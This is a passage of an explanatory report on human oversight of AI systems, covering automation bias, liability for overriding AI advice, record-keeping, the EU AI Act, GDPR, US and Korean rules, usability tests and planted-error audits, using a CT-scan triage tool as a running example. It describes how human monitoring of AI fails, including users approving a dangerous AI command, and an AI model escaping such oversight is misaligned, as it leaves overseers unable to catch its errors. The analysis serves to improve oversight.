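| Dignitary | Ensure that a human being deals with the person affected | A conversation with the patient |
| Accountability | Be someone who can bear liability or censure | Control that matches the liability |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has considered human values | A clear account of what she considered |
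| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to be slow |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | A salary |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | Skill at explaining |

One person can do several of these jobs, but the jobs may conflict. A radiologist who is there to slow things down will look bad if the hospital judges her on how many errors she corrects per hour. Someone who sits with a frightened patient may do the dignitary job very well without improving a diagnosis, so she would wrongly appear useless in an experiment on accuracy.

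Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", the most famous of which was by Fitts. They recommend that lawmakers state which job they want the person to do and then regulate the person and the machine as one system. Uber employed Vasquez to provide resilience, but without a partner or regular checks on her attention she was poorly placed to do so, and she ended up with the accountability job instead.

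When a law treats a system differently merely because a person is involved, companies have an incentive to describe their products as involving one. In their paper on humanwashing, Wilson and colleagues discuss the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which has since been withdrawn. The proposal created this incentive by excluding systems in which a human played a role.

### Blame for overriding the machine

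If people judge a professional more harshly for rejecting a machine's advice than for following it, she has a reason to follow it whether or not it is right. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Respondents judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care as more reasonable than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care gained no similar protection.

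*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested a case similar to the CT example. Some of the 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with about 56% if there was no AI and 50% if the AI had missed it too.

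A radiologist who knows this has a reason to pass on flags that she believes are false. In the earlier example, a missed bleed does as much harm as 20 false alarms, so she should dismiss a flag only when she is more than about 95% sure that it is false. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss feel 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she will want to be 99% sure. When she is between 95% and 99% sure, the patient will have further tests mainly for her protection. This pressure can help, since she was dismissing ten correct flags per thousand scans and might now dismiss fewer. But it pushes her to pass on more flags whether she overrides the tool too often or too seldom.

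Mock jurors who read a short description may decide differently from real jurors who listen to experts for days, but doctors may still act on what they expect juries to do. Bernstein and colleagues also found that telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient towards the radiologist. A hospital that records its tool's false flags therefore gives its staff some protection when they use their own judgement.

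### Accountability above the loop

Some financial regulators have begun to place less weight on having a person approve each decision. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important.

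There is a good case for that order of priorities. Software that screens card payments may make thousands of decisions a minute, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Britain already requires banks to name senior managers who answer to regulators for particular parts of the business. A senior manager can change the staffing, the alert thresholds and the supplier, so holding her accountable better matches responsibility to control. In the CT example, the equivalent would be to hold the manager who ignored the false flags accountable for them.

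Naming a responsible executive doesn't remove the need for staff lower down who can fix mistakes. A customer whose bank wrongly blocks her rent payment needs someone who can release it today, and a regulator's interview with an executive next year won't help her. An executive may also sign for a system she doesn't understand, which would make her the crumple zone. Naming an executive is useful only if she receives the information she needs and has the power to suspend the system.

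### Records of a decision

All of these judgements depend on reconstructing what happened, and memory is a poor substitute for records. The pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study, for example, "remembered" signals that had never appeared. The Tempe investigation shows which records matter.

| Record | What it helps to settle | What it showed in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| What the system detected, concluded and did, with times and the software version | Whether the machine failed | Detection at 5.6 seconds, then changing classifications |
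| What the screen displayed and what the operator touched | Whether she had a warning or was busy with her work | Vasquez had not been using the car's tablet, as she had told investigators |
| What the operator could see and where she was looking | Whether she could have acted | She was looking down, and the street lighting was better than the car's video suggested |
| Training, workload and staffing | Whether her employer gave her a fair chance | Uber had trained her for two-person crews, then put her on her own |
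| Managers' decisions and checks | Whether people with more control used it | Uber could not document how often it had checked the cabin videos |

For the CT tool, the hospital would need to keep the scan as the software received it, the score, the threshold and the marks on the screen. It would also need to record when the radiologist opened the scan and dismissed the flag, why she dismissed it, and how many flags she had handled that night. Some laws already require automatic logs. But a log covering only the software and the radiologist would show to the second when she dismissed the flag and omit the manager's month-long delay. An investigator would then find plenty of evidence against her and very little against the manager, so the hospital should also record who set the threshold, who complained about it and what anyone did in response.

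Who holds the records also matters. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the Key Largo crash, and that an expert for the plaintiffs later recovered it from the car's computer. A hospital would be in a weak position if it had to rely on the software company for evidence that might make the company liable. It can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the logs and writing access to the company's update history into the purchase contract.

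## What laws require and how compliance can be tested

Oversight laws contain three kinds of duty. A presence duty requires a person to take part in a decision or be available to review it. A means duty requires that person to have the information, training and authority to change the outcome. A performance duty requires the person and the system to do the task well enough together.

A hospital can meet a presence duty by putting a radiologist on the rota, and much of a means duty by training her and giving her an override button. To meet a performance duty, it has to measure how many bleeds she and the CT software find between them. (The companion chatbot laws mostly fall outside this scheme, because their users aren't supervising anything.)

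| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duty | Proof it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, exemption from labelling AI text | Organisations that publish the text | Presence | That someone reviewed the text and someone is responsible for publishing it |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that supply high-impact AI | Presence | Documents on human supervision and other safety measures |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that make decisions about people | Presence in the text, means in regulators' guidance | That a person took part and could have changed the decision |
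| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations that make decisions about people | Means | That human involvement was "meaningful" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Means | Technical documents, instructions, assigned overseers and logs |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The defence department | Means, plus tests of the weapon | Realistic trials and senior officials' approval |
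| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Means, with some performance | Tests before use, an impact assessment, and operator training and assessment |
| US human factors guidance for medical devices | Device manufacturers | Performance | A test in which users carry out the riskiest tasks |
| Draft EU Annex 22 | Medicines manufacturers | Performance | A measured baseline and records of how operators perform |

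### The EU AI Act clause by clause

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The CT tool would normally count too, because it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body.

Article 14 sets out what the provider must build. The table below follows the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* and adds what each clause might mean for the CT tool.

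| Clause | Requirement | For the CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, with suitable interface tools | A screen on which the radiologist can check a flag against the scan |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | Allowing for a tired radiologist who clicks through flags |
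| 14(3) | Measures match the risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | The company builds an undo control and tells the hospital when to arrange a second reader |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Knowing that the tool struggles near the base of the skull |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | A training module or a notice |
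| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Knowing what a score of 68% refers to |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Dismissing a flag or moving a scan up the list |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can stop the system, and it halts in a safe state | The list returns to order of arrival |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, nobody acts on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it | Does not apply |

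Nearly all of this concerns what overseers are able to do. The clause on automation bias is the weakest because it covers only overseers' awareness of the bias, not the bias itself. A provider could satisfy it with a training slide that doesn't improve anyone's detection rate, since such training didn't reduce omission errors in experiments by Skitka and colleagues.

The stop clause is better because it also covers what happens after someone presses the button, which is when the trouble with the 737 MAX's cut-off switches arose.

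The two-person rule is the only clause that specifies how many overseers are required. Countries can drop it for police, migration, border and asylum work, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation, if their law considers it disproportionate. Requiring the two people to check separately is sensible, although both may still make the same mistake if the photograph is blurred.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, which circumstances could make it dangerous, what oversight measures it needs and how to collect its logs. The accuracy figure describes the system alone, so a provider can comply without telling the hospital how well radiologists perform when they use it.

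The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must follow the tool's instructions, monitor how the tool works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, so they may already be deleted if a patient sues two years later.

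Article 26 of the EU AI Act leaves a hospital free to organise its own resources. The "necessary support" that the hospital must give the people overseeing an AI system could be read to include enough time per scan, but the article sets no minimum, so a hospital that gives its radiologist ten seconds per scan can still argue that it complies.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety parts of them, such as the CT tool.

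A company that puts one unit of a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. But a CT tool first sold to private clinics in July 2028 could stay outside Article 14 for years. The exemption gives the manufacturer a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the tool easier to supervise.

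The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. In those cases the Commission can limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14. Medical devices are among the products it will consider. The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

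The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on how providers manage quality, in October 2026. The rest are still in development, so companies don't yet have an official European test of whether their oversight is effective.

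McClune (2026) complains in the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says how companies should provide the required human or how anyone will enforce the duty. The first complaint is fair until the standards arrive, but the second is too strong, because national authorities will enforce the duty with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for large companies.

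### Labelling AI text

The Act already gives organisations a reason to involve a person. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI produced it. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

Gibson (2026), in *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect*, describes the review as "substantive", but Article 50 refers only to "a process of human review or editorial control". An editor who reads a 600-word article in 20 seconds arguably meets that wording. The requirement that someone take responsibility does more to ensure careful review, because a publisher that answers for errors has a reason to look for them. As with the liability cases, that helps only if the responsible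 person can also slow the process down.

### Decisions made "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. People keep some protections under all three exceptions, including the right to ask for a human to intervene when the exception is a contract or consent.

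European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 to stop organisations from avoiding the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a person approve everything. The law appears to require only that a person be involved, but the guidelines, which don't bind the courts, call for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

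The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't have one, and the agency that did would not be required to give it to her.

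This limits the legal protection an organisation gets from having a person in the loop. A benefits agency whose officers follow a fraud score in almost every case may be in the same position as the bank, even if an officer signs each letter. But the ruling leaves open how much reliance is too much.

Britain rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act names only one factor for judging this, which is how far the decision relies on profiling (automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

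The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, provided that people can learn about them, comment, contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive information such as health data. For a British hospital using the CT tool, the radiologist's role could determine which conditions apply. If she only clicks "accept", the diagnosis may count as an automated decision, even if the hospital thought a doctor had made it, and the hospital may need the patient's explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

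### Federal agencies and Korea

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), White House memo M-25-21, sets rules for most federal agencies. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights, health or access to services. Agencies must presume that certain listed uses, including patient diagnosis, are high-impact.

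Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It must also write an impact assessment that compares the benefits with the agency's existing process, and have someone who wasn't involved in development review it. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train and assess the operators, provide suitable human oversight, and offer a timely human review to people the system affects. It also needs a fail-safe where practicable.

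Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this or stop using the system. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

The memo is closer to a performance duty than the EU's Article 14 because it calls for assessing operators and comparing results with the old process. AGORA's archive copy, *Memo 25-21* (2025), also requires chief AI officers to set up ways of measuring how effective high-impact systems are in use. But Vought's memo sets no pass mark and gives the public no enforceable rights.

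The phrase "principal basis" also gives agencies a way to avoid the minimum practices, because they can argue that their staff merely take a score into account. The SCHUFA judgment raises the same question of how heavily a person relies on a score, and override records would be useful evidence in both cases.

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that supply high-impact AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically feasible, protect users and keep documents on their safety measures. They must also provide for human management and supervision of the system. The Act doesn't define how good that supervision must be, so it sits near the presence end of the table. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

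### Human judgement over the use of force

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. For weapons, Vought refers agencies to the defence department's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last reissued in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Under that wording, a commander may exercise judgement by choosing where, when and against what kinds of target a weapon may operate, so a person need not approve every shot. The directive also sets requirements for the interface, such as clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. Exceptions include some systems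 that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

In a 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*, the memorandum requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate within the law and government policy. It gave officials 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems. FedAgent reports no change to Directive 3000.09, so "appropriate" human judgement appears to remain the standard for weapons.

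"Controllable" and "appropriate judgement" are different requirements. A drone that obeys a recall signal is controllable, but its operator may have had no time to judge the target. The directive permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review, whereas Anthropic has resisted the use of its models in them. The government's dispute with the company is partly about whether a supplier can insist on more human control than official policy requires.

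### Testing a device with the people who will use it

Most of these rules leave the regulator to judge from documents whether oversight works. Makers of medical devices have a more direct method. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described it in 2016 guidance called *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. Human factors validation is a test of whether the intended users can operate the finished device without serious mistakes. It runs roughly as follows:

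1. The manufacturer describes the users, the places where they will work and every part of the interface.
2. It identifies the critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all.
3. It tries out early versions on small groups and fixes the problems it finds.
4. It recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, none of them its own employees.
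5. It gives them the training that real users would get, and lets some time pass so that they can forget some of it.
6. They carry out the critical tasks with the final design, in realistic conditions and without help.
7. Observers record mistakes, near misses and difficulties, then ask each person what happened.
8. The manufacturer works out why each mistake occurred and whether a design change could prevent it. If it makes an important change, it tests again.

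For the CT tool, the critical tasks would include acting on a correct flag, finding a bleed the software missed and continuing to work after switching the tool off. Radiologists and emergency doctors would be tested as separate groups, so the company would need at least 30 people. Realistic conditions would include a dim room, a full worklist and frequent phone calls.

The FDA's guidance sets no pass mark for these tests. One serious mistake among 15 people can mean the design has to be changed if a better layout would have prevented it, while several mistakes may be acceptable if nothing more can reasonably be done and the benefits are large. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to convince the FDA in some other way.

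Fifteen users are enough to find common problems. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* users runs into it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of users affected | Chance that 15 users reveal it | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96.5% | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 79% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 26% | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 299 |

A usability test with 15 radiologists will almost certainly reveal a button that confuses one radiologist in five. It will probably miss a mistake that only one in 50 makes, although a hospital with 50 radiologists should expect one of them to make it. Even if all 15 participants do a task perfectly, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, because a test of 15 people would still miss a problem that common about one time in 20.

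The formula also assumes that the problem can appear during the test. A rested radiologist who knows someone is watching won't have dismissed a dozen false flags that night. Adding participants won't fix this, but longer sessions with a realistic share of false flags might.

For some image-reading software, the FDA also looks for a reader study, in which doctors read the same cases with and without the tool. This directly measures how well doctors and the software perform together. Tools that only move urgent scans up the list have generally reached the US market on evidence about the software alone, although their effect also depends on how radiologists use the reordered list.

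### Planted errors

A hospital needs a sample of the software's mistakes to measure what share of them its radiologists catch. In the running example, the software misses five bleeds in 1,000 scans, so the hospital would need about 18,400 scans for 92 missed bleeds to occur naturally. It would learn about some of them only when patients came back in a worse state.

It can instead take old scans whose diagnosis is now certain, remove the software's flag from some that show a bleed, and mix them into a practice list. Airports test security screeners in a similar way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and afterwards shows the screener whether she found them.

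The number 92 comes from the usual formula for a margin of error. If radiologists catch 60% of missed bleeds, a test with 92 planted ones will measure a rate within about ten percentage points of that 95% of the time. With 20 planted ones, the margin is about 21 points, too wide to tell a good department from a mediocre one. If the planted misses make up 5% of the list, the test takes 1,840 scans. At a minute each, that is about 31 hours of work, or two hours for each of 15 radiologists. The result would describe the department as a whole, because six planted bleeds per person are too few to assess individuals well. Differences between radiologists would widen the margin somewhat.

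Missed bleeds would then be ten times as common as in real work. People find a larger share of what they look for when it turns up often, so the test would probably overstate the department's performance. Planting fewer errors over several months would be more realistic but slower.

Planting errors in live work is even more realistic, but riskier. The hospital has to make sure that a false scan never enters a real patient's record and that planted cases don't delay urgent ones. It should also tell staff that the programme exists, but not which scans it involves. It should use the results to fix the tool and the workload before using them to judge individuals, because radiologists who expect to be punished for a miss will flag everything.

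The test should include correct advice as well. A radiologist who rejected all of the software's output would catch every planted error.

### What an override rate can show

Counting overrides is easier, because the software already records them, but the count doesn't separate good overrides from bad ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans with 200 errors, the better radiologist corrected 120 errors and changed 49 right answers to wrong ones, so she overrode the tool on 169 scans, or 1.7%. Someone who overrode it on 169 scans at random would have the same rate, but would correct only about three errors and introduce about 166 new ones. That would leave about 363 errors, compared with her 129.

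A low override rate proves just as little. Suppose a reviewer overrides 14 answers in 10,000. If the tool made ten errors, she might have caught nine of them and wrongly changed five correct answers, which would be excellent work. If the tool made 200 errors, she missed at least 186.

A regulator should therefore avoid setting a minimum override rate. Staff could meet it by rejecting a few correct answers each week, which would leave patients worse off. Courts that ask whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score could create the same incentive if they looked only at how often the lender's decisions matched the score.

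Changes in the override rate are more informative. If it falls from 1.7% to 0.5% over three months without a software update or a change in the mix of patients, staff may have stopped checking. If one radiologist overrides the tool five times as often as colleagues with similar cases, she may have noticed a problem with it or misunderstood how it works. An auditor can use these patterns to decide where to plant errors and which disputed scans to follow up.

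### The draft rules for medicines factories

European regulators have proposed building this kind of evidence into the rules for making medicines. Annex 22 would cover AI in work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would bar generative AI and other models with variable output from critical work. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, written by a compliance consultant, reports that the 2025 consultation drew about 1,300 comments. The annex was still a draft in early November 2026.

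If a person makes the final decision, the draft lets the manufacturer test the model less. The manufacturer must then monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process" and keep records, and in some cases the operator may have to check every output. The consultant considers these requirements harder to meet than model testing, since most teams have more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

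Another clause, headed "No decrease", requires the new process to perform at least as well as the one it replaces. The manufacturer therefore has to measure how well its staff do the job today, which many organisations have never done.

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, however, as one of the consultant's own cases shows. A drug company used AI to rate how serious production incidents were, and its quality team approved each rating. Every rating looked plausible. But when the company compared several months of results by site, it found that one site's incidents had all been rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It gave lower ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing, so it underrated some high-risk incidents.

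The reviewers had been perfectly consistent, and planted errors might not have exposed the problem unless they included some from the packaging site. The company found the problem by looking at totals, and it now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. The trade in Annex 22 is therefore safe only if the manufacturer also checks for patterns that no single reviewer could see.

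### Should laws require performance tests?

The best argument for performance tests is that people can have all the means of oversight in Article 14 and still fail. The testers in Anthropic's coding study could reject any command, but 86% of them approved a dangerous one. A checklist would not have detected this failure, because the "reject" button worked and the users had full authority to use it.

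Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of compliance tests, from checklists to experiments. A checklist might include whether the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust the system too much, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can complete it in an afternoon, but it may show compliance without showing that the oversight works. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available. A company would find it harder to explain away a detection rate measured in an experiment.

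Cost is the most common objection. Langer and colleagues point out that experiments take significant resources and require people trained in fields such as psychology or human-computer interaction. The 31 hours in the example cover only the radiologists' time, and someone also has to choose the scans, run the sessions and analyse the results. This is a modest amount of work for a large hospital but may be too much for a clinic with two radiologists.

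The provider can bear much of this cost by running one large test and sharing the results with its customers. Each hospital would then need only a small check that its own staff and workload resemble those in the test. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers aren't clear enough. That seems right for low-risk uses. But where a missed error can kill someone, even clear checklist answers are poor evidence, so the experiment should be done too.

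Laboratory tests are also artificial. Participants know they are being watched, their mistakes harm nobody, and sessions end before boredom sets in. A good result therefore may not carry over to real work, but a bad result is still informative. If rested radiologists under observation catch only 30% of planted errors, they are unlikely to do better when tired and unobserved. A regulator could treat the laboratory test as a minimum requirement and use planted errors in live work to check performance on the job.

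Fairness is harder to test than bleed detection because, as Laux points out, people must first agree on what a fair outcome is. Langer and colleagues add that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Performance tests therefore work better for safety than for fundamental rights. An agency can still test narrower tasks related to rights, such as whether staff notice that two applicants with identical records received different scores.

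The law also has to define acceptable performance. Annex 22 and M-25-21 both use the existing process as the baseline. This is practical but sets a low standard, because people with AI usually do better than people alone but often worse than the AI alone. A hospital could pass a "no decrease" test even if its reviewer makes the software's results worse. Where the law allows full automation, regulators should also ask for the software's score without a reviewer.

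Finally, systems change after approval. A test of version 3 may reveal little about version 4. Langer and colleagues say nobody has settled whether to retest after every update or change of staff. Repeating the full test each time would discourage companies from fixing faults. The FDA already lets device makers seek advance approval for a plan of future changes and the tests that will accompany them. A plan for the CT tool could require the company to run each new version on a fixed archive of scans. Radiologists would not need to repeat the test if the new version flagged nearly the same scans, but they would need a new round with planted errors before release if false flags doubled.

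Such a plan covers changes to the software but not a hospital's decision to halve its night staff. Vought's memo comes closer, because it counts a change in the conditions of use as a significant modification if the change makes earlier evaluations misleading.
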